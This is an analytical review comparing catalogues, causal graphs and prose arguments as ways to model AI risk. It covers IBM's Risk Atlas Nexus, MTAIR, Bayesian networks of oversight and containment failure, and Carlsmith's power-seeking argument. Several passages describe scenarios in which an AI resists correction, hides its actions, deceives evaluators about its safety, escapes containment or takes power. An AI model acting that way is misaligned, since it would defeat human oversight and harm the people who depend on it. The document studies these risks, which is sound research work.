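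An organisation that has sorted its systems by one taxonomy will be reluctant to start again with another. In *AI Risk Atlas*, Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) at IBM propose leaving the existing taxonomies as they are and recording how their entries correspond. IBM's AI Risk Atlas is one of these taxonomies, and the team's tools for connecting it to the others are called AI Atlas Nexus (formerly Risk Atlas Nexus).

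*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that links nine taxonomies, including those of NIST and MIT, through an ontology that draws on AIRO and DPV. In the paper's example, someone plans a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and gives advice. A language model suggests risks, including "Confabulation", NIST's term for made-up output. The user selects it and sees NIST's definition, related risks from other taxonomies, and any controls and tests linked to them. This is close to what the official in the Uber example wanted. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report positive informal feedback but no test of whether the tool helps people choose better mitigations.

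IBM's *Risk Atlas Nexus Quickstart* includes a search that finds recommended actions only through links between taxonomies. The graph in its example held 518 risks, 237 recommended actions and 13 controls. A query for actions against "toxic output", an entry in IBM's own Atlas, finds none. The quickstart then looks up risks in other taxonomies that the graph marks as related, and collects their actions. However, perhaps nobody has judged whether those actions also help with toxic output. The graph also had a place for incidents but contained none, so the official's question about past harm would have gone unanswered.

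How far one can trust a borrowed action depends on how close the neighbours are. Many published comparisons don't give this information. A crosswalk is a table that sets two documents side by side, and in NIST's crosswalk between its own AI framework and an ISO standard, the ISO clause on design appears beside two NIST functions, "Govern" and "Map". That tells readers where to look, but not how much the texts have in common. IBM's *Class*, the page of the Nexus documentation that defines a risk entry, distinguishes five kinds of match:

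| Match from A to B | What it means |
|---|---|
| Exact | A and B can stand in for each other in a wide range of searches |
| Close | A and B can stand in for each other in some searches |
| Related | A and B have some association |
| Broader | B is a broader concept than A |
| Narrower | B is a narrower concept than A |

Even an exact match between two terms means only that a search for one can replace a search for the other. It doesn't establish whether a countermeasure for one risk also works on the other.

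The Atlas entry for "Hallucination" covers output that is inaccurate or untrue with respect to the model's training data or input. It lists two related risks, NIST's "Confabulation" and "Overreliance" from a list by OWASP, a software security organisation, but doesn't specify the kind of match. Recording both as close matches would be reasonable for a search, since a reader worried about false output should also learn that people tend to believe it. But if someone then treated "Overreliance" as an exact match, they would be counting false output and people's belief in it as the same risk.

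Then a programmer simplifies the data by turning every close match into an exact one. Hallucination is now the same as both confabulation and overreliance, so those two are also the same as each other. But confabulation is something a model does, whereas the Atlas defines overreliance as a person accepting a model's output when it is probably wrong. A company that trains its staff to double-check answers would get credit for reducing confabulation, although its model makes up as much as before. The Spanish officers who trusted VioGén's scores would count as a case of confabulation, although VioGén calculates a score from a questionnaire and makes up no text.

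The sample rows in IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* link "Violent Crimes" and "Nonviolent Crimes" to the same Atlas entry, "Harmful output". The rows are fine as they stand because they use loose relations ("related" and "see also"). If both links were treated as exact matches, they would imply that "Violent Crimes" and "Nonviolent Crimes" are the same category.

Each row in a mapping file can record who made the link, when, and by what method. People can write the rows by hand, or have software propose them by comparing the texts or by asking a language model whether two risks might be related. IBM calls human verification of the result "essential" and, on the download page for its *AI Atlas Nexus* software, describes the mappings between taxonomies as "proposed". A user who needs to rely on a link should therefore check how it was made.

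Some taxonomies would have few exact matches however carefully people worked. The Atlas groups risks by where they arise, for instance in the training data or in the output. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which offers a rival scheme for auditors, points out that regulators group them by domain of harm, and that this makes the Atlas harder to match to legal requirements. The Atlas entry "Data bias", for example, sits under training data, but the bias could affect hiring, lending or policing. No single legal category is its equivalent, and an editor would need several looser links. (The Eticas taxonomy is now in Nexus too, so its users will face the same difficulty from the other side.)

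### MIT's datasets on one page

The MIT AI Risk Navigator, released on 21 April 2026, links the MIT AI Risk Initiative's datasets of risks, incidents, governance documents and mitigations. It uses the initiative's own domains and subdomains as a common index, so it needs no mapping between taxonomies. Previously, anyone who wanted to compare the datasets had to open each in turn. A page for a subdomain such as "False or misleading information" now gives its definition and a few findings, then shows the risks that authors have described, the incidents on record and the governance documents that address them. A search for "facial recognition" covers all the datasets at once.

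Its makers describe these pages as "co-location rather than synthesis", with the connections "left for the reader to draw". They are right to be modest, because two records need only share a category to appear on the same page. A policymaker can quickly see that a subdomain has many incidents and few rules, but not whether any of those rules would have prevented any of those incidents.

A reader of one page won't notice two faults in the shared index. First, it assigns each incident to only one risk domain, although many incidents span several. If the Navigator files the Uber case under unfair discrimination, as the AI Incident Database does, a reader who opens the page on unequal performance across groups won't find it. Second, the governance documents come disproportionately from the United States. The initiative states both limits and restricts the comparisons it shows accordingly.

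At the April release, the Navigator's developer was still "exploring" a systematic mapping from risks to mitigations. Nexus links some risks to mitigations, though not toxic output itself. The Navigator shows the official with the Uber case more of the incident record than Nexus does, but she has to work out for herself what would help.

### Whose definition of risk?

A shared vocabulary gives every database that adopts it the same definitions, but some of those definitions are in dispute, including that of "risk". The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with the severity of that harm, while ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". In a note reproduced in ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, ISO adds that people often express risk as consequences combined with their likelihood, which is close to the Act's definition. However,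 an unexpected benefit can still count as a risk under ISO's definition but not under the Act's.

Golpayegani and colleagues adopted neither definition. AIRO defines a risk as "the state of uncertainty associated with an AI system" that could cause harm, and describes it by its sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity. This definition leaves out benefits, which suits a law about harm. AIRO also treats likelihood and severity as details of a risk, not as what a risk consists of. This is practical because an editor can record a risk before anyone has estimated it, as happened with the Uber record, where the severity is missing.

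Tying every risk to an AI system is harder to defend. It works for Proctify and Uber's face check, which are products with providers, but it works badly for competitive dynamics, the race between developers that MIT's expert panel ranked second for severity. That risk comes from how companies behave towards one another, not from any particular system. Someone who built a catalogue strictly on AIRO's definition would have trouble fitting it in, and might leave it out without deciding it was unimportant.

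Linked databases can also share definitions. IBM's schema repeats AIRO's definition almost word for word and applies it to every risk entry in Nexus, including those from the MIT repository, most of whose sources never define the term. MIT's own categories settle a different kind of dispute, by having coders record whether a human or an AI system caused each risk. Slattery and colleagues accept that this is a simplification, because many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour together. Uber and Manjang's side disagreed over who or what was the cause, and a coder filling in the field would have had to take a side or enter "other".

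A good reply is that AIRO's choices are visible and replaceable. AIRO records the source of its definitions, so a user can see that "consequence" comes from ISO and "AI provider" from the AI Act. The documentation also notes changes in wording, such as AIRO's definition of a consequence referring to a risk where ISO's refers to an event. Because the vocabularies are modular, someone who rejects VAIR's lists can keep AIRO and write new ones, and someone outside the EU can use DPV without the AI Act extension. AIRO also leaves open what kind of thing may have a risk, so an editor could attach competitive dynamics to an industry, although this would stretch the definition.

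Recording the source of each definition answers the charge that a vocabulary hides its assumptions, at least for people who read the documentation, but it does less for those who only run queries. Someone who counts the risks across the nine taxonomies in Nexus gets one number, with no warning that the word means different things in different taxonomies. Recording sources also helps least with "risk" itself, because Golpayegani and colleagues wrote that definition themselves and have no outside document to cite. But a spreadsheet with an undefined "risk" column is no more neutral, because each contributor applies their own meaning and later readers can't find out what it was.

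## The case for causal graphs and probability models

Modellers think that catalogues and vocabularies leave out information needed for the decisions they are supposed to support. To choose a measure, the official with the Uber case needs to know what the measure would act on and what else depends on that. She can't learn this from a list of controls or a shared category.

Dependence matters because parts that work well separately can still do harm together. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a company's hypothetical mental health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a service from another supplier classifies the result as a crisis, and someone who was briefly stressed gets a formal report on file. An auditor who tested only the language model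 might find that it responded sensibly to what it received. Improving that model wouldn't help much, because the wrong classification came earlier. The auditor needs to know which parts affect which others, and a causal graph records this.

### Fault trees and influence diagrams

A fault tree starts from the event its author wants to prevent, called the top event, and works down through the events that could cause it. Logic gates connect the layers. An event above an AND gate requires all the events below it, while an event above an OR gate requires only one. An event tree works in the other direction, from one initial event to its possible outcomes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 study of reactor safety was the first to use both on a large scale, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

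Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to an accident that has never happened. Their top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. They consider only a superintelligence that grows from a "seed AI", which improves its own hardware or software so that each version creates a more intelligent one, a process they call takeoff. The catastrophe requires six conditions, joined by AND gates.

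They also borrowed from influence diagrams, in which an arrow runs from one event to another that it affects, and some of the nodes are decisions. The decision nodes show where an intervention would act. These are the six conditions, with the interventions that Barrett and Baum attach to each:

| Condition | Interventions attached |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through takeoff is possible | None |
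| Someone creates a seed AI | Review boards |
| Containment fails | Review boards; enhancing human abilities; built-in confinement; other AIs that enforce limits |
| Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail | Encouraging safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | None |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | None |

If any one of the six is false, this catastrophe can't happen, so the tree already suggests where to look for protection. Review boards, which would assess the riskiness of research projects, appear in two rows because they could stop someone from building a seed AI or make its developers contain it. A catalogue of mitigations would probably list them once. The blanks are informative too. Nobody can change whether superintelligence is possible, but a reader might ask whether anything could be done about deterrence. (Barrett and Baum chose their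 interventions as illustrations, and mention an argument that nobody could deter an AI with such an advantage.)

They draw separate arrows to the lowest events in a branch, because a measure may work better on some than on others. Under safe goals, they distinguish three kinds of attempt, five ways each could go wrong, and failure before or during takeoff, so encouraging safety research could have 30 different effects. For example, it may be fairly easy to persuade developers to attempt a mathematical proof of safety before takeoff, but it may be too late to fix a flawed theory once takeoff has begun.

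The drawings are less complete on side effects. Barrett and Baum write that enhanced humans might keep up with a slowly improving AI, but might also build an unsafe one themselves. Only the first effect has an arrow, so someone who compared the interventions from the drawings alone would overrate human enhancement.

Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, because many of the values were highly uncertain and would have needed a good deal more research. They were also unsure of the logic at one gate, which they labelled "AND/OR?". Developers might build four kinds of safety measure into a seed AI before takeoff, and it was unclear whether one working measure would be enough or all four would have to work.

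That question can matter more than the probabilities. Suppose each of the four measures independently has an even chance of failing. If one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four do, and the probability of that is 1 in 16, or about 6%. If all four must work, the probability of failure is 15 in 16, or about 94%. Better estimates for the individual measures would help little until someone settled which gate to use.

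### From a map of disagreements to MTAIR

By 2019, debates about AI risk had become long and tangled, with arguments that rested on other arguments made elsewhere. That year, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of some of the crucial disagreements so that people could see which hypotheses bore on which others.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) aimed to extend this map and turn it into a model that could calculate probabilities. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers topics from reasoning by analogy to scenarios in which AI takes over. That is too much for one readable diagram, so the team divided the model into modules, each a box that opens to show a smaller graph.

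The first modules concern inputs, such as progress in hardware and competition between developers. They feed modules about how high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do) might arrive, how suddenly its abilities might then grow, and whether training might produce a system with goals of its own. Other modules represent research agendas in AI safety and whether they succeed. All of these eventually feed the failure modes, which are the model's main outputs.

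One failure mode, catastrophic misalignment, requires the leading AI project to be misaligned and to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the rest of the world. The project would then use this advantage disastrously. The AI itself is misaligned only if people fail to align it in advance and cannot correct it afterwards. Whether they can correct it depends on whether the AI accepts correction. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on whether it hides what it is doing and how much time people have to notice.

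The other failure modes cover worlds where no project gains such an advantage and humanity gradually loses control. The team describes three versions:

- AI systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want, and civilisation drifts irreversibly off course.
- Many misaligned systems seek influence and together take power from people.
- AI does what its owners want, but competition between the owners destroys most of what people value.

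The graph helps in choosing an intervention here. Alignment research could prevent the first two, but the third doesn't depend on misalignment, so it needs a different remedy. Someone who found all three filed under loss of control in a database could easily miss this.

However, an arrow in MTAIR means only that information about one node should change the estimate for another, so not every arrow is causal. For example, one module contains analogies, including some from human evolution, which may be evidence about how hard it is to build intelligence. These links are evidential, like NIST's tests in the Uber example, and don't offer a way to make AI safer. A reader who wants to use the graph to choose an intervention has to check which arrows describe causes.

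The team planned to ask experts for probabilities and let users replace them with their own. This work was still largely at the planning stage when the team presented the map in 2021. The 2022 summary report describes software that "can incorporate" probability estimates, which is a weaker claim than having results.

Some parts of the model need little more than arithmetic. One module calculates how long the leading project would take to outgrow the rest of the world's economy. A project that started with 1% of the world economy and doubled every year while everyone else stood still would take almost seven years. If its lead over its rivals were longer than that, it would take over by growth alone. The team treats this as an upper bound on the advantage needed, because people have seized countries through political manipulation without first owning half the economy. No such calculation exists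 for the chance that a safety agenda succeeds, and the team calls its model of how these agendas affect the outcome approximate.

It also admits that the logic of the failure modes is more black-and-white than it should be. The model leaves out, for example, the possibility that people lose control temporarily and then regain it.

### Two safeguards and one cause

In MTAIR, the speed of AI progress affects both requirements for catastrophic misalignment. Faster progress gives people less time to catch and correct misbehaviour, and it also puts the leading project further ahead of its rivals. Estimating the probability of each requirement separately and multiplying the two would therefore give the wrong answer. A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows the size of the error.

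A developer relies on two safeguards, oversight and containment. Oversight means people notice dangerous behaviour and stop it. Containment means the system can't reach anything important even if oversight fails. Harm occurs only if both fail, and each fails with probability 0.10. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01.

Now suppose that the developer is sometimes in a hurry, with probability 0.25, and that haste makes both safeguards worse:

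```
                   Haste
                  /     \
                 v       v
     Oversight fails   Containment fails
                 \       /
                  v     v
          Harm (only if both fail)
```

Each safeguard fails with probability 0.28 under haste and 0.04 without it. Once we know whether the developer is in a hurry, the two failures are independent, so we can multiply within each column:

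| | Haste | No haste |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this situation | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Oversight fails | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Containment fails | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Both fail | 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.0784 | 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 |
| Contribution to the total | 0.25 × 0.0784 = 0.0196 | 0.75 × 0.0016 = 0.0012 |

The total is 0.0196 + 0.0012 = 0.0208, slightly more than twice the first estimate. Each safeguard still fails with probability 0.25 × 0.28 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.10, so testing oversight alone or containment alone would not reveal any change. The total is higher because the safeguards tend to fail together. If oversight has failed, the developer was probably in a hurry, and the probability that containment also fails is 0.208 rather than 0.10.

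This graph and its probabilities form a Bayesian network. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. The probability of a complete story, such as "haste, oversight fails, containment fails, harm", is the product of the matching table entries. The probability of harm is the sum of the probabilities of all the stories that end in harm. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decision nodes.

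The developer can make only one improvement. It can hire better overseers, which would halve the probability of oversight failure whether or not the developer is rushed, or it can change its schedules so that it is never rushed.

| | Harm if the failures are independent | Harm if haste affects both |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0.0100 | 0.0208 |
| Halve oversight failure | 0.0050 | 0.0104 |
| Remove haste | Not in the graph | 0.0016 |

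Better overseers halve the harm in either graph. Removing haste cuts it by 92%, but someone using the first graph would never consider this, because haste isn't in it. Missing arrows can change both the estimate and the choice of intervention.

The comparison is slightly biased against improving oversight, since few developers could eliminate haste entirely. But reducing the probability of haste from 0.25 to about 0.115 would do as much good as halving oversight failure, so the developer can compare the costs of those two changes.

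All this assumes that haste causes the failures. Suppose instead that careless managers neglect both safeguards and also rush, but rushing does no damage by itself. The developer's past records could show the same probabilities. But if the board ordered these managers to slow down, they would be just as careless, and the probability of harm would stay at 0.0208. Judea Pearl, who formalised Bayesian networks, later developed a method called do-calculus for predicting what happens when someone deliberately changes a variable. It requires a causal graph as well as the probabilities.

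### Finding the nodes and estimating the losses

To do this for a real AI system, an assessor first has to decide what the nodes are. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is harder than for a power grid. Engineers can divide a grid into generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. A modern neural network has no such parts. It may also fail in a way that nobody put in the tree, much like a control system that rewrites its own logic while running.

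Their framework therefore starts from a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the actions it can take, and the areas of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths forward from these features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. They record their assumptions and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is no record of past failures to calculate exact values from.

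Likelihoods of 0.01 and 0.0208 could easily fall in the same band when the bands are that wide. The assessor who left out haste would then report the right band but still choose the less effective measure.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did put numbers on their graphs. The team, led by the organisation SaferAI, built Bayesian networks for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each network, the expected yearly loss is the product of four factors:

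- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts each makes in a year
- the probability that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from a successful attack

The third factor breaks down into steps from ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques. An attacker has to succeed at every step, so the steps are joined as if by an AND gate. A step may include several techniques. Sometimes the attacker needs all of them, sometimes any one is enough, and sometimes the attacker can try only one.

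The team first estimated each factor for attackers without useful AI, from crime statistics, case studies and expert review. It then estimated how the factors change when attackers have an AI that can solve security tasks of a given difficulty, taken from two public benchmarks. (Nine human experts supplied these estimates for one scenario, and a language model playing the part of experts supplied them at scale.)

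The AI's benchmark score is a root node of the network and plays the same role as haste in the small example. A more capable AI makes several steps easier at once, so their probabilities rise together. The team also asked for the probability of each step given that the attacker had succeeded at the one before. This is suited to estimating how often whole attacks succeed, but Murray and colleagues point out that the network doesn't give the probability of succeeding at one step given success at another.

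Expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Losses from phishing rose the most. Losses fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, but these decreases are not reassuring. The simulated experts did give a reason for them, which was that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower ranges of estimates than the team had used for the baseline, and this alone lowered the average. The team presents its results as illustrations and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

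The structure is still useful for choosing interventions. The four factors multiply, so halving any one of them halves the expected loss, but a defender has to find out which is cheapest to reduce, or look for a measure that reduces several. Restricting attackers' access to capable AI would be such a measure, because the AI node affects all four. But the team assumes that attackers have full access, so the network has no node for a developer's safeguards. A user could simulate perfect safeguards by setting the AI's ability back to the baseline, but would have to extend the network to study imperfect ones.

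*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes networks for a different purpose, to determine whether a risk has crossed a line that should trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. They would include defences as nodes, to show how a new attack capability and a new defence together affect the risk. Unlike SaferAI's networks, which already produce estimates, these are still a proposal, and the paper lists research gaps.

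### Why not draw every arrow?

A missing arrow can be very misleading, but each arrow added makes a probability table larger, and someone has to fill in the rows. A node with two possible states and three direct causes, each also with two states, needs a table with eight rows. With ten such causes, it needs 1,024.

Dependence between the estimates causes a similar problem. Five parameters form ten pairs that might be related, and ten parameters form 45. For instance, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat the parameters as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". But they add that each relationship included in a model is one more thing to estimate, and that the uncertainty in that estimate can outweigh the benefit of including the relationship. The modeller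 has to decide which dependencies matter and may decide wrongly.

Missing pathways are a related problem. A network that covers nine kinds of attack leaves out losses from any other kind, so the sum of its losses is closer to a minimum than to the total. That may be acceptable for comparing interventions, but it is worse for certifying that a system is safe.

Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where the 22 experts were moving towards the view that the field needs several models, because a model good at showing whether a risk has crossed a threshold may be poor at comparing mitigations. Using several models also provides a check. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage and still both rank intervention A above B, which is often all a decision-maker needs. This is a good argument for modelling because it doesn't depend on the exact numbers, but the agreement means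 less if the models share an omission, such as leaving out the effect of haste on the overseers.

There are no loss statistics for human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces pathways to such outcomes without attaching probabilities. The paper calls this failure-mode analysis, after a method in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and score each for how often it occurs and how easily someone would detect it. Its version leaves out the scores. One illustrative pathway runs from a hazardous use or behaviour of AI to real effects, then to their spread, a failure to intervene, a civilisation-scale catastrophe, a failure to recover, and a permanent loss.

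The main requirement of a causal graph is a separate argument for each arrow. Evidence that AI can cause serious disruption supports the early arrows but leaves the later ones open, since people live in many places and might survive and rebuild. A benchmark result supports even less of the chain. Arguing for each arrow separately is useful even without numbers, because it stops an author from treating strong evidence for one step as support for the others.

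Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that barriers along a pathway can share weaknesses. Their analysis separates prevention from recovery, but both may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure. A weak government is more likely to let a disaster happen and less likely to be able to lead the recovery. Its weakness is a common cause of both failures, like haste in the small example.

### Feedback loops

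The graphs so far have no loops, but effects often influence their own causes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs reacted to one another's trades, to explain feedback. In feedback, a system's output becomes part of its input, which can amplify or dampen what the system does. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes slower loops, in which an AI's output can influence how people behave, and their behaviour then becomes data for training the next version.

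A Bayesian network can't contain a loop. Suppose two companies are racing each other, and each hurries with probability 0.9 if the other hurries and 0.1 if it doesn't. By the multiplication rule, the probability that both hurry is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that neither hurries is also 0.81. The probability that only the first hurries is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the same is true of the second. These four cases are the only possible ones, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.64. The rule works only if one can start with a node that has no causes in the graph and proceed from causes to effects, and a loop has no such node.

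One solution is to divide time into slices and give each variable a separate node in each slice. What company A does in January affects what company B does in February, which affects what A does in March:

```
  January             February             March

  A hurries  ----->   B hurries   ----->   A hurries
```

No arrow leads back in time, so the graph has no loop and the multiplication rule works again. If A hurries in January, B hurries in February with probability 0.9, and A hurries in March with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If A doesn't hurry in January, the probability that it hurries in March is only 0.18. The model therefore shows how strongly A's haste affects its own later behavior through its rival, B.

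This approach quickly makes the graph large. Tracking two companies monthly for a year takes 24 nodes, before adding oversight and containment. The same probabilities can be reused each month only if the companies keep reacting in the same way. In cybersecurity, reactions often change because attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month. Jackson and colleagues consider time-indexed nodes feasible but warn that they greatly increase the number of uncertain estimates. One alternative is to keep the graph static and replace it often, although workshop participants doubted that the field has enough resources to keep up. Another is agent-based modelling, in which a program simulates the companies or attackers individually and lets them react to one another.

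Causal loop diagrams keep the loops and leave out the probabilities. Each arrow has a plus sign if the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions:

```
  A's haste  ------(+)----->  B's haste
      ^                           |
      +------------(+)------------+

  A's haste  ------(+)----->  Accidents
      ^                           |
      +------------(-)------------+
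```

In the upper loop, more haste leads to more haste, so the loop is reinforcing. In the lower one, haste leads to accidents, which make the company more careful, so that loop is balancing. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of minus signs, and reinforcing otherwise.

Such a diagram takes little effort to draw and can suggest interventions that the small Bayesian network couldn't. An agreement between the companies would weaken the arrows between them, and compulsory reporting of accidents could strengthen the lower loop. But when both loops are present, which one prevails depends on how strong and how fast each link is, and the signs don't show that. If a rival reacts within weeks, while an accident takes a year to investigate, the companies may go on speeding up for most of that year. To find out which loop will prevail, a modeller has to replace the signs with equations, which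 again need numbers, and simulate them.

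## The case for prose

Someone has to find a reason to believe that an arrow belongs in a causal graph before a modeller can give it a sign or a probability. Defenders of prose think finding that reason is most of the work, and that arrows and database fields have no room to explain it. An arrow from haste to failed oversight represents only the claim that haste makes overseers worse. In a paragraph, a writer can give the evidence for that claim, admit that it comes from another industry, and explain why it should still count.

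Joseph Carlsmith's work is a good test of this view because he used both a long written argument and a short calculation. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, he asks how likely people are to lose control of AI systems by 2070 and be permanently disempowered by them. He focuses on "APS" systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They also plan how to achieve objectives, using models of the world good enough to represent what they could achieve with power over people.

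Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises and estimates the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Estimate | Product so far | Pages of argument (roughly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 3 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 4 |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 16 |
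| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 8 |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | 7 |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5% | 1 |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. He also warns readers not to rely on the original figures. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varies between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

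The six estimates fit on one line, but a reader who saw only that line would miss the roughly 40 pages of argument behind them, how much thought went into each one, and Carlsmith's general doubts. He gives premise 6 the highest estimate but says he hasn't thought about it very much. His 65% for premise 1 comes mostly from forecasts that he doesn't discuss in the report. His general doubts are that specific visions of the future are usually wrong and that most of the people he discusses these issues with are already worried about them.

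### One premise as a record and as a node

Premise 3 might look like this in a database:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Risk | Power-seeking AI |
| Claim | Safe systems are much harder to build |
| Probability | 40% |
| Date | By 2070 |
| Source | Carlsmith, 2021 |

In a graph it would be a single node:

```
  Alignment is hard (0.40)  ----->  Power-seeking does major damage (0.65)
```

The most serious loss in shortening Carlsmith's premise to "alignment is hard" is the comparison. He claims that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe systems that people would still want to deploy. This could be false even if safe systems remain very difficult to build, because liability, regulation or fear of a public backlash might make systems of doubtful safety unattractive to deploy. A funder who saw only the shortened version would probably pay for technical research and never consider liability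 law.

The node also leaves out the reasons for the 40%. Carlsmith thinks that training a system very strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A system could pretend to be safer than it is, but he calls this a fairly specific behaviour, because the system would have to care about being deployed and the pretence would have to be undetectable. A reader who thinks such deception is common can tell from this passage which way to move the 40%, but the node gives them only the number to disagree with.

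Finally, the node doesn't show what kind of uncertainty the 40% represents. Carlsmith is fairly confident that *fully* safe systems would be very difficult to build. But the premise is about systems that are safe in the situations they will actually meet, and he finds the difficulty of building those much harder to judge. His 40% partly reflects that he doesn't know. An engineer might also write 40% after seeing a part fail in 40 of 100 tests.

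Longterm Wiki has a record of the whole argument, titled *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*. Its custom fields give the type of model ("Probability Decomposition"), the target risk and a "Combined Estimate" of ">10% by 2070". Its list of sources is empty. The label "Combined Estimate" suggests that the six published numbers combine to more than 10%, but they combine to 5%. A sentence of description on the same page explains that the estimate began at 5% and later rose.

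Small changes of wording also matter. A table in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches the paper's claims to Carlsmith's premises. It pairs premise 3 with the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals, but the two are "not identical", according to a note above the table. Someone could be nearly certain that a few misaligned systems will appear and still give Carlsmith's premise a probability of 40%, because a few could appear even if safe systems were easy to build. An editor who treated the two claims as the same would make this person look inconsistent.

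A modeller could improve the graph by splitting "alignment is hard" into the difficulty of building safe systems, the attractiveness of unsafe ones and the chance of undetected deception, then attaching liability law to the second. But the modeller would have to read Carlsmith's 16 pages to know where to split the node, and a later user who wondered why deception has a low probability would need to read them too. A database can have a field for the reasons, but an editor would have to fill it in with prose.

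### Definitions, objections and careful wording

Some disputes about AI risk concern what a claim means. "Instrumental convergence", for instance, is the idea that agents with many different goals would all have reason to seek power, because power helps with most goals. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* aims to clarify this concept before criticising the theorems cited in support of it. This matters because a little more power is useful for almost any goal, but the claim that an AI would try to disempower everyone needs further argument. A node labelled "instrumental convergence" in a causal graph could stand for either claim.

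Prose also lets an author answer an objection where it arises. Premise 6 would be false if intelligent systems all came to value what is truly good, since a future under their control might then be a fine one. Carlsmith replies that if programmers tell an AI to lose at chess, it won't discover that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty, however intelligent it becomes and even after it learns what people mean by "good". He allows that intelligent agents might converge on similar objectives for other reasons, such as the benefits of cooperation, and finds those harder to assess. He gives the premise a 5% chance of being false.

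The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a large synthesis that states its findings in prose, though it also sorts the risks into three broad categories and provides a glossary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It reports, for example, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. This finding is hard to show in a causal graph, because an arrow from the models to the weapons would overstate it, omitting the arrow would understate it, and adding a probability would require an estimate that the tests didn't provide.

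Wording of this kind also makes it easier for a large group to agree, which isn't always good. Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. One reader may take "plausibly" to mean 5% and another 40%, without either noticing that they disagree. Carlsmith says he uses numbers for this reason. He thinks a rough figure communicates his view better than a phrase such as "significant risk" and makes it easier to argue with.

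### Do many steps make a conclusion look unlikely?

Some of Carlsmith's critics think his calculation misleads because he split the argument into steps and multiplied their probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass, gave him at best an even chance at each, and multiplied. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

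The main error is the one from the example of the two safeguards, where haste made both of them fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was one chance in three that Trump was a strong candidate, who passes each stage with probability 0.9. Otherwise he was a weak one, who passes each with probability 0.3. Taken alone, each stage still has an even chance:

1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5

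But the probability of passing all six is much higher than the 1.6% that six independent even chances would give:

1/3 × 0.9⁶ + 2/3 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.18

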